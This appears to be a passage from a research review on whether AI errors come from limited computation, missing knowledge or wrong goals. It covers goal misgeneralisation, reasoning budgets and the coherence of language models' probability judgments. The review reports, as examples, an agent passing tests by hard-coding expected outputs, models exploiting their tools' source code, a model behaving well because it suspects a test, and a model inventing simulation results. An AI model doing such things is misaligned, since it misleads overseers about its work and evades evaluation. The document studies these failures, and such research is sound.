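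Collecting more choices would make the 70% estimate more accurate, but it would not separate β from Δ. Economists have the same problem with this formula, which they call the logit model. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that they usually set the precision to 1 and estimate the values on that scale, but warns that the true precision still exists and matters when they apply the model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the precision is known, choices determine the differences between values, although adding the same amount to every value does not change the choice probabilities.

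Random choices may also mean that the options are hard to compare. Someone choosing between two flats that differ only in rent will nearly always take the cheaper one, but may choose inconsistently if the flats also differ in size, noise and distance from work, even when one would suit them much better. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) develops tests for separating difficult comparisons from small differences in value. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) gives a condition on response times under which noisy choices reveal preferences without any assumption about how the noise is distributed.

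### What changing the budget adds

Suppose that the first option is right, and that more computation raises β but leaves Δ unchanged. An agent that values the right option more will then choose it more often. For example, tripling β would raise its rate of choosing that option from 70% to 93%. An agent that values the wrong option more will choose the right one less often, and the same change in β would lower its rate from 30% to 7%.

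In this simple model, an observer who knows that β is positive doesn't need to change the budget, because any agent that chooses the right option less than half the time must value the wrong one more. But real agents also have habits and first impressions that computation can correct. A term b for this initial leaning gives

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + βΔ

Now three quite different agents can all start at 30%:

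| Agent | Original β | Three times β | Six times β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the right option more, but has a misleading first impression (b = −1.85, βΔ = 1) | 30% | 76% | 98% |
| Has no information about which option is better (b = −0.85, βΔ = 0) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Values the wrong option more (b = 0, βΔ = −0.85) | 30% | 7% | under 1% |

Subtracting the log-odds at the smaller budget from those at the larger one removes b and leaves (β₂ − β₁)Δ. If β has risen, this difference has the same sign as Δ. This works only if the extra computation goes into the reasoning behind each choice, not into a vote over many choices.

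A negative Δ does not prove that the goal is wrong. Δ is the difference in value as the agent sees it, so a false belief about which option serves the right goal can also make it negative.

The test also assumes that β is positive, meaning that more computation makes an agent better at achieving its goal. A perverse planner with the opposite goal would make the same choices at every budget. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to experiments too, because a policy already includes what the agent would do under each intervention. The assumption seems reasonable for most purposes, but it comes from the experimenter, not the data.

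Research on agents that discount future rewards at different rates offers a formal parallel. For one class of problems, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which the behaviour of two optimal agents with the same goal but different discount rates determines that goal, up to a constant. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that more goals fit the behaviour when the discount rates are unknown. Varying a limit therefore reveals the most about the goal when the observer knows how the limit varied. An experimenter can measure the length of a reasoning model's trace but not the resulting β.

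The assumption that Δ stays fixed is harder to defend, because reasoning can bring up new options or make a model forget its instructions. Suppose a coding agent intends to fix a bug, but during a longer trace it reads the test file and notices that it could pass the tests by writing the expected outputs into its program. If β doubles from 1 to 2 while Δ falls from 1 to −1, the probability of the honest fix drops from 73% to 12%. The experiment would correctly show that longer reasoning did harm, but it would be wrong to infer that the agent had preferred the cheat all along.

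In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), agents had to meet performance targets without breaking safety constraints. In some cases, a larger model read the source code of its tools and exploited settings that a smaller one had left alone. In others, a larger model identified the consequences of an unsafe shortcut, refused to take it and reported that it had missed the target. These models differed in size, not reasoning budget, but longer reasoning could plausibly have either effect.

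Δ can also change in the reassuring direction when a model has the wrong goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that such a model may behave well because doing so is useful to it. If the model infers during a longer trace that it is being tested, it may choose the right option more often and look like a limited agent with a good goal.

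### Inferring a hidden budget

The noisy-choice formula does not account for how hard it is to find the better option. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the orange star is hard to find, the agent goes to the blue one. A limit on how far ahead the agent can look explains why its behaviour changes with the difficulty of the search, whereas noise in its choices does not.

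Their method treats the agent's budget as a hidden variable:

P(action) = Σ P(budget | agent) × P(action | goal, budget)

The sum runs over all possible budgets. The method searches for the goal and the distribution of budgets that together make the observed actions most probable. This would normally require a separate calculation for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by assuming that agents use an anytime algorithm, which can stop after any step and still give an answer. Running the algorithm once up to the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

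Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44% of actions in new positions, compared with 20% for a noisy-choice model, and recovered the agents' limits almost perfectly. The noisy-choice model showed no significant differences between the agents. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards. The goals were therefore harder to recover than the limits, even when the behaviour was generated by the same algorithm that the method assumed.

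They then applied the method to people playing a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the listener would interpret the words. They inferred that the weakest players used only literal descriptions, while stronger players sometimes allowed for the listener's interpretation. Overall, the method was no better than the noisy-choice model at identifying the colour the speaker meant.

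In chess, the budget was the amount of search before a move. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The time allowed is a useful check because the rules set it independently of the players' behaviour. The method predicted 44.2% of moves, slightly more than the 43.8% for an alternative method that varied how strongly the search relied on the player's usual moves.

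However, the chess experiment doesn't show that the method can separate a limit from a goal, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player was trying to win. They learned the values of positions from about 6 million moves and held those values fixed while they estimated the budgets. With reasoning models, by contrast, researchers can count the tokens in a trace, but they don't know what algorithm the model carries out with those tokens.

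### Capability failures and wrong goals in trained agents

Experiments on this question in trained agents began with research on how agents behave when their surroundings change after training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers did not intend.

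Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

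"Go to the end wall" would also explain this behaviour, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agents passed through it and kept going right all 114 times they reached it. This ruled out the wall as the goal, because the two explanations predicted different actions once the wall was permeable.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule for each situation. In a small grid, the test put the probability of goal pursuit at more than 99.9% when the agent went to the wrong destination, and at about 7% when the agent had memorised a route and got stuck. The test requires a list of possible goals and an assumption about how well agents pursue them, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

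Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. They count an agent as able if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some extra training, would make it do the task well. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order, the agent followed the guide skilfully, even though it could observe the penalties it was accumulating and would have done better by standing still.

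Language models can fail in a similar way. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher model ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a calculation. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered correctly only after the user told it. The model could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

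More recent agents also fail in ways that lack of skill does not explain. *No More, No Less* (2026) examined agents that encountered both relevant cues and distracting instructions during their tasks. Many acted on both, doing what the user wanted but also something the user had not asked for. GPT-5.5 had the highest task capability of the agents tested but a comparatively low score for keeping to the task.

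*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why this distinction affects which remedy to choose. Improving an agent's inaccurate model of the world should reduce capability failures, but if the agent's goal is wrong, the same improvement can make matters worse by helping it plan more competently towards that goal. The budget test relies on the same reasoning, but it gives the agent longer to deliberate instead of a better model of the world.

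### Four diagnostic tests

An experimenter can combine the budget test with three others. The first is to ask the same question again, as Hägele and colleagues did to measure how much errors vary. The second is to supply information the model may lack. The third is to change the scoring criterion, either by telling the model about the new one or by retraining the model on it. Retraining may be necessary if earlier training has fixed the model's goal.

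Each test should change only one thing, but giving a model information can also reduce the computation it needs. Telling a model that 89 divides 8,633 would correct its error if it had stopped dividing too early or relied on a false shortcut, but probably not if its goal was to agree with the user. Letting it reason for longer without the hint could then distinguish the first two causes.

The table gives the results to expect if the model's goal stays the same during the test and recognising the test does not change the model's behaviour.

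| Test | Too little computation | Missing or false knowledge | Wrong objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Answers often vary, unless every attempt stops at the same point | A false belief usually repeats the same error, while a missing fact leads to varying guesses | Errors usually serve the same goal, though the answers may differ |
| Allow a longer trace | The error shrinks | The error remains | The error remains or grows |
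| Supply the missing information | Little changes, unless the information replaces some of the computation | The error shrinks or disappears | The error remains |
| Change the score | Little changes at the same budget | The error remains, though the model may abstain instead of guessing | Behaviour shifts towards the new score |

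## Do language models' probability judgments look like small samples?

If a set of judgments breaks the rules of probability, at least one of them must be wrong, so some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. The Bayesian sampler predicts which rules people will break and by how much, so researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models.

### Sums that should equal zero

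Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran the first direct test. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models, all long superseded, about 24 pairs of weather or political events in 2025. For a pair such as "cold" and "rainy", a model estimated the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. It had to reply with only a number.

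Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight sums that equal zero if the judgments are coherent. Two of them are:

P(cold) + P(rainy) − P(cold and rainy) − P(cold or rainy)

P(cold) + P(rainy but not cold) − P(cold or rainy)

In the Bayesian sampler, the prior adds β / (N + 2β) to every average judgment, where N is the number of samples and β is the strength of the prior. These additions cancel in the first sum, which has two positive and two negative terms. The second sum has one more positive term than negative terms, so one addition remains. With five samples and β = 1, this sum averages 1/7, or about 0.14. Sums with two extra positive terms should average twice as much.

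All four language models showed this pattern, as people do. They also showed a second human regularity. When Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times, the answers varied most if their average was near 50% and least if it was near 0% or 100%. Plotting variance against the average gives an upside-down U, which the sampler also predicts:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) / (N + 2β)²

The results fit small samples, but they also fit other explanations. A model that answered 50% to every question would produce the same pattern of sums, with larger deviations. Costello and Watts's account, in which people misread some of their samples, also predicts the pattern, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data do not distinguish it from the Bayesian sampler. They prefer the sampler because training a model to predict the next word can be described as implicit Bayesian inference. That argument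 does not involve a number of samples that an experimenter could increase. It also assumes that word order does not matter, which they concede may not be true of individual tokens.

The larger model in each family had smaller deviations and less variable answers, as if it drew more samples. But larger models also contain more knowledge, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sampling.

More recent models look less as if they judge probability from small samples. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 everyday inferences, such as whether traffic was worse than usual after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each one was from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models rated each 30 times. People disagreed most about inferences of middling likelihood. The models rarely gave middling ratings,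 and their ratings almost never varied as much as people's.

The lack of variation is weak evidence, because the 30 people differ in their experiences, while the model's 30 answers all come from the same weights. The avoidance of the middle is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian sampler, whose prior pulls judgments towards 50%. A model that sampled one case and reported the raw share of hits would also avoid the middle, but its answers would jump between 0% and 100% from one attempt to the next. Kamath and colleagues measured spread with differential entropy, which is low even when answers cluster at two extremes, so their measure does not rule out such a model.

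### Inferring a hidden cause

In these experiments the events were stated in the question. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested judgments that depend on something the model has to infer. In one problem, a newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette reports that a textile plant will not close. The Gazette may be a careful source or a careless one, and the model can judge which only from records of past reports. The law of total probability says that the chance of closure must equal

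P(careful) × P(closes | careful) + P(careless) × P(closes | careless)

The correct values are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash put each of these questions to the model in a separate call, so that no answer could influence another, and compared the direct answer with the one that the parts imply. The difference, called the residual, is

r = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of the implied answer

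where the log-odds of p is log(p / (1 − p)). If a model's parts imply 30.7% and its direct answer is 35%, r is about 0.20. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

A residual can arise because answers change from call to call or because the judgments consistently disagree. To separate these, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Residuals of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 average to zero and suggest instability. Residuals of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 suggest that the inconsistency would survive further rewording. An average of three noisy values still contains a third of their variance, so Potash subtracts it:

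persistent residual² = average of (mean r over the three wordings)² − noise² / 3

The table gives the results in log-odds, with 95% intervals for the persistent residual.

| Model | Average size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
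| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were coherent to within about two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had equal average residuals, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero. Averaging several answers should therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but leave a large part of Gemini's.

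Residuals were close to zero on the simpler problems that stated every number. When the event was a conjunction of several claims, the average residual was 0.17 for Gemini and 0.38 for Haiku even with every number given, and 0.64 and 0.80 when the evidence was verbal ("usually", "most sources are careful"). In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors. Working from the parts did not reliably help, since the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases.

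### What a small sampler would have done

If random sampling produced all of the rewording noise, then with β = 1 and probabilities near 50%, Haiku's noise of 0.64 would correspond to at least 5 samples per judgment, and GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.16 to at least 150. This conversion is rough because the wording itself can change an answer, but it suggests that the most coherent models do not behave as if they had only a few samples.

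The Bayesian sampler also predicts persistent residuals. If the hidden cause has two states, z is the probability of the first, and x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of the event in each state, then the average direct answer exceeds the average implied answer by

Nβ / (N + 2β)² × (2z − 1) × (x₁ − x₂)

provided that every judgment uses the same number of samples. For the textile plant, with five samples and β = 1, the gap is only 1.3 percentage points, even though the direct answer averages 36.2% and is 5.5 points too high. Most of the distortion affects both answers equally and cancels. A low residual is therefore compatible with a considerable pull towards 50%.

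Potash found that persistent residuals differed from problem to problem and had no common direction across models, and concluded that they come from each model's training rather than a shared heuristic. Variation between problems does not support this conclusion, because the sign of the sampler's gap also depends on the problem. The differences between models are better evidence for it. On the verbal problems with conjunctions, Gemini's direct answers were on average lower than its answers about the parts implied (−0.32), and DeepSeek's were higher (+0.19). If both models were sampling, they should err in the same direction on the same problem, unless they divide their samples among the questions differently.

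One error was too exact for sampling to explain. A problem described 300 batteries from two production lines and asked what share would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. The correct answer is 60.5%, which accounts for technicians having used slow charging mostly on one line. DeepSeek instead answered the easier question of what share kept their capacity among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its answer of 67.35% matches that share exactly (132 of 196), even though in separate calls it had given every number needed for the correct calculation. GLM made the same substitution for fast charging.

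### Reasoning length and coherence

The two most coherent models wrote the shortest traces, but they differ from the others in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The amount of reasoning a wording led to was almost unrelated to how coherent the answers were, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.13.

Potash ran each model at only one reasoning effort setting, which was medium for four of them, low for Grok, and high for GLM and DeepSeek, so the study does not test the effect of reasoning effort. Trace lengths differed between wordings, but the experiment did not control these differences, and they may have been too small to matter. The estimates of noise and persistence also rest on only 83 comparisons from 57 problems. The results show that long traces do not guarantee coherent judgments, but a model might still become more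 coherent with a larger budget.

### Bets that lose money whatever happens

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models' probabilities are coherent by using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that seem fair to someone with certain beliefs but are sure to lose money. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a given date and an 88% chance that it would not. A person with those beliefs would pay 35 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it happens and 88 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. Together the bets cost $1.23 and always return $1.

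Filbry and colleagues checked three rules in ten scenarios each: that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, that a stricter condition is never more likely than a looser one, and that two phrasings of the same question get the same answer. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of rule and model allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked them in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

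The first figure overstates the problem, because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small. Two answers that each vary by a few points will seldom add up to exactly 100%. Potash, who measured the size of deviations, found that the probabilities of a hidden cause's possible states typically added up to within two points of 100%, even when they came from separate calls.

The improvement within one conversation resembles what the Bayesian sampler predicts when a person uses the same samples for two judgments. A simpler explanation is that a model with its earlier answer of 35% in context can subtract it from 100, which makes the answers consistent without making either more accurate.

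### Updating beliefs with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off in the same models, which comes closer to testing the effect of computation. In a game called ProteinWorld, a model had to identify an invented protein from measurements. The instructions stated how the measurements were distributed for each protein, so the researchers could calculate the correct posterior. In an easy example with four proteins, Gemma 4 gave these probabilities after one measurement:

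| Protein | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 64.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Nebulase | 35.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| The other two | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without reasoning, all five models gave probabilities that differed substantially from the correct posterior. After a full game, they gave the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal player did. With reasoning on, the three models that offered it came close to the correct posterior, and one matched the ideal player throughout. Their remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of tokens. Reasoning also helped in a game of twenty questions about animals, although the probabilities in that game came from the model's token predictions when reasoning was off and from its written answers when reasoning was on.

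Gemma answered 64.3% because it poorly calculated how strongly the measurement favoured Xylocorein, and reasoning corrected the calculation. The answer is close to the 66% that a sampler taking one sample with β = 1 would give on average. But Gemma gave no probability to the two excluded proteins, while that sampler would have given them substantial probability because its prior pulls every low probability upwards.

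Reasoning was not enough in a harder version of the game, where the posterior has no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed estimating it by random simulation, but it couldn't run one and invented the results. In one example it gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough averages and ruled out two proteins with correct probabilities of 16% and 26%. When it could run code, it wrote a program that drew a million samples, and all four of its probabilities were within two points of the correct ones. The error came from too little computation, but fixing it required running code rather than writing more text.

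### Choosing evidence and using it

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, use "sampling" to mean gathering evidence from the world. A player sees four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. The player presses one button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then says which is the biased one. The best strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. The researchers divide any shortfall into two parts:

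- Sampling loss is the best strategy's success rate minus the rate that an ideal judge would achieve with the player's evidence. It measures how badly the player chose the buttons.
- Inference loss is the ideal judge's success rate minus the player's own. It measures how badly the player used the evidence.

Neither inference loss nor sampling loss measures how many samples a model draws internally. Across eight models, high reasoning effort reduced inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points compared with low effort, but reduced sampling loss by only 3.0. GPT-5 mini's inference loss fell from 11.4 points to 1.2 and its sampling loss from 7.9 to 4.1, so at high effort its sampling loss was the larger of the two. The 46 people who completed the study showed the opposite pattern, with an inference loss of 5.8 points and a sampling loss of 1.5.

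The number of tokens does not explain why inference improved more. At high effort, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens to choose each button and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

The traces show how reasoning helped. In one game, gpt-oss-20b at low effort wrote that button C had been red twice and chose C. At high effort it listed all 15 rounds, found that A had been red 3 times out of 4 and C 5 times out of 7, and correctly chose A. But it chose A because A had the highest share of red, which is not a reliable rule. One red in one press is a share of 100% but multiplies the odds that the button is the biased one by only 1.8, while nine reds in ten presses is a share of 90% and multiplies those odds by about 40. In this trace, the extra computation fixed the model's incomplete count but not its faulty rule.

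### Asking for several estimates at once

If small samples were the problem, averaging several estimates from the same model might help. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared single answers with sets of five weighted estimates. Only 11 of 45 preregistered tests showed a reliable effect in either direction, and some of these compared other features of the questions. The largest effect was an increase in error when models were asked how likely an outcome was after learning that it had happened. On this task, gpt-oss-120b erred by 10.7 percentage points more with five estimates than with one, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 erred by 4.2 points less.

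The five estimates are not independent samples, because the model writes each one after seeing the previous ones. When asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. These numbers look like a range around an answer it already had. In a follow-up experiment, requesting weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points. Using the weights in the average, instead of counting all five estimates equally, changed these measures by less than 0.1 point.

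Jhang also found that when GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave their ratings in separate calls instead of a single call, they rated conjunctions 2.3 to 3.4 points higher relative to the less likely part. This agrees with Filbry and colleagues' finding that models are more consistent when they can see their other answers.

### A familiar problem in new words

The clearest evidence for stored shortcuts comes from Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a list of options without writing any reasoning. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a classic conjunction problem, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to this problem, but wrongly in all 500 responses to an adapted version with the same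 logic.

The 500 repetitions add little, since Jev always returns its most probable option and would repeat a choice unless the probabilities were nearly equal. The probabilities are more informative, with Jev assigning about 90% to the correct option in the classic version and under 3% in the adapted one. The Bayesian sampler can produce a conjunction fallacy, but it doesn't explain near certainty in opposite answers to two problems with the same structure. Memory of a famous problem would explain the difference. In a further 30 conjunction tasks, Jev violated the conjunction rule in 54% of responses, and its accuracy depended heavily on the wording and the order of the options.

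### Separating samples from shortcuts

Small samples could still explain the judgments of older models that answered immediately, and the part of newer models' inconsistency that varies from call to call. Small samples explain little about errors that are exact, confident or dependent on familiar wording. Shortcuts learned in training would explain those errors better, though none of these studies has identified such a shortcut inside a model.

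An experiment could separate the two by asking the same model a set of related questions at several reasoning budgets, repeating each question many times at every budget. If reasoning adds samples, bias and variation should fall together. With β = 1, going from 5 samples to 50 would reduce the leftover in the second weather sum from 0.14 to 0.02, and the typical variation in a judgment of an even chance from 16 percentage points to 7. In Costello and Watts's account, only the variation should fall. If a shortcut produces the answer, a larger budget should make little difference until the trace switches to a proper calculation, when the error should disappear abruptly.

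A second test is to reword the problem. The sampler's average error depends on the probabilities and the number of samples, so it should stay roughly the same when an unfamiliar problem with the same structure replaces a famous one. A shortcut tied to particular words or situations should fail when those change, and Jev's answers did fail in this way.

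## Dividing errors into repeated and random parts

If a model has a wrong goal, its errors should keep serving that goal when someone asks the same question again, whereas an error from an unlucky random sample may not recur. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues used this difference to conclude that advanced AI systems' failures on long, hard tasks will mostly be erratic. Their measurements are useful, but they provide less evidence about wrong goals than this conclusion suggests.

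### The "hot mess" hypothesis

The idea comes from a blog essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later worked on the study. Many people worry that a very intelligent AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal so single-mindedly that it caused a catastrophe. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that this worry depends on intelligent systems also being coherent, meaning that they consistently pursue a fixed goal. People are more intelligent than other animals, but they change their minds and undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein therefore proposed that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and in a footnote predicted that variance will account for more of a superintelligent system's failures than bias will.

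Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with the help of 14 scientists. Some listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five then ranked the whole list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the instructions combined several ideas, including whether a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A large company with many goals might score badly on the first criterion even if it pursues each goal competently. Sohl-Dickstein also warned that people may see no pattern in plans they don't understand, and that a less coherent agent can still be more effective. If effectiveness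 is roughly ability multiplied by the share of it used coherently, an agent with an ability of 100 that uses 30% of it coherently achieves more than an agent with an ability of 10 that uses 80%.

### How the division works

Hägele and colleagues replaced the rankings with a measurement. For each question, they divided a model's average error over many attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

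Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. The version they used for programming is the easiest to follow. An attempt scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, and the target is always 1. If a model passes a test in a share p of its attempts, its average score misses the target by 1 − p, and the division becomes

(1 − p) = (1 − p)² + p × (1 − p)

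For a single test, the variance divided by the error is therefore just p. The table compares two models on one test:

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The second model makes one eighth as many errors, and even its variance is smaller, but its error-incoherence is much higher.

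Suppose all tests have equal weight, and we pick one of the model's failures at random and let the model try the same test again. The error-incoherence ratio is the chance that the new attempt passes.

Multiple-choice questions need a different calculation, because a model can be wrong in several ways. The main version in the study uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

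bias² = D(correct answer, central answer)

variance = average of D(central answer, answer on one attempt)

To find the central answer, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the model's probabilities across attempts, then rescaled the result into probabilities that add up to 1. They report similar overall patterns with the Brier score, which squares the differences between probabilities.

### The tasks and the models

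All of these calculations need a target, so Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a defined right answer:

| Task | What the model had to do | What counted as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | Probability given to wrong options |
| MMLU | Answer up to 5,700 general-knowledge questions | Probability given to wrong options |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real software problems, with up to 250 messages and an hour for each | Failed tests |
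| Model-Written Evals | Answer questions about matters such as self-preservation and changes to its training | Answers that differ from the one labelled safe |
| Synthetic optimiser | Imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function | Distance from the lowest point |

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, so none of these models is recent.

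The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as the randomness of sampling. A check with 100 attempts showed that the overall estimates stabilized at about 30, although estimates for single questions may need more.

On GPQA, they also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models for the probability of each option instead of one letter. A model undecided between two options can then give each 50% on every attempt, which counts as bias with no variance. Variance in this format means the model's stated probabilities change from attempt to attempt, much like the rewording noise Potash measured in probability judgments.

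For the synthetic optimiser test, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, on examples of the optimiser's steps. They always took the most probable token when testing these models, so the variance comes from 4,096 starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one problem.

### Long traces and large budgets

Hägele and colleagues first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence was higher for questions with longer traces, and on SWE-bench for tasks with more actions. In the Qwen3 family, the rise was nearly the same at every model size, even though the larger models were more accurate. On SWE-bench, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise. The researchers also removed the answer options from the safety questions and converted each free-text answer into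 a list of numbers representing its meaning. These answers generally varied more when the traces were longer.

But models reason longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong, so this comparison mixes length with difficulty. Some online critics therefore called the result trivial. They argued that harder tasks cause more slips but give no reason for a wrong goal to become more common, so slips must make up a larger share of the errors. This explanation is plausible, but the result wasn't inevitable. Hard questions also expose false beliefs, which cause repeated errors, and in the simple version of the measure, lower accuracy on a test means lower error-incoherence.

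The easy questions may also contribute to the pattern. When a model is almost always right, many of its few remaining errors could come from mistakes in the answer key. If a model always gives the correct answer to a mislabeled question, its error on that question would count as pure bias. Hägele and colleagues assumed that no labels were wrong.

To separate length from difficulty, they divided the attempts at each GPQA question into those with longer and shorter traces than the median. For SWE-bench, they divided the attempts by number of actions. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. To see how this is possible, suppose that short attempts always pass test A and always fail test B, while long attempts pass each test half of the time. Both groups pass half of all tests, but error-incoherence is 0% for the short attempts and 50% for the long ones.

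Finally, Hägele and colleagues changed the reasoning budget on GPQA, using the low, medium and high settings of the OpenAI models and budgets of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. This gave a different result:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with longer average traces | Lower | Higher |
| Longer attempts at the same question | About the same | Much higher |
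| Larger requested budget | Higher | Slightly lower, except for Claude Sonnet 4 |

The third comparison is the most relevant to whether more computation removes errors, because the researchers set the budget. In the other two, the model determined the length of the trace, and whatever made the trace long may also have made the answer unpredictable. For example, when two answers are about equally likely, the model may alternate between them, which produces a long trace and a final answer that could be either one, and stopping it earlier would not make the answer more predictable.

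A critic suggested another explanation for the second comparison. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of a question's options, whereas a long one can support any of them. Long attempts would then reach different answers more often because of the question, whichever model answered it. The experiment can't rule this out.

The budget result covers only a few models on one benchmark, and requesting a larger budget does not guarantee a longer trace. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models go back and correct mistakes, but they found no clear support for this in the Qwen3 traces. The word "Wait", which often marks a correction, had no consistent relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA. On MMLU, more frequent use of it was associated with higher error-incoherence. If "Wait" does mark correction here, the MMLU result may again reflect models checking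 their work more when they are unsure.

### Larger models

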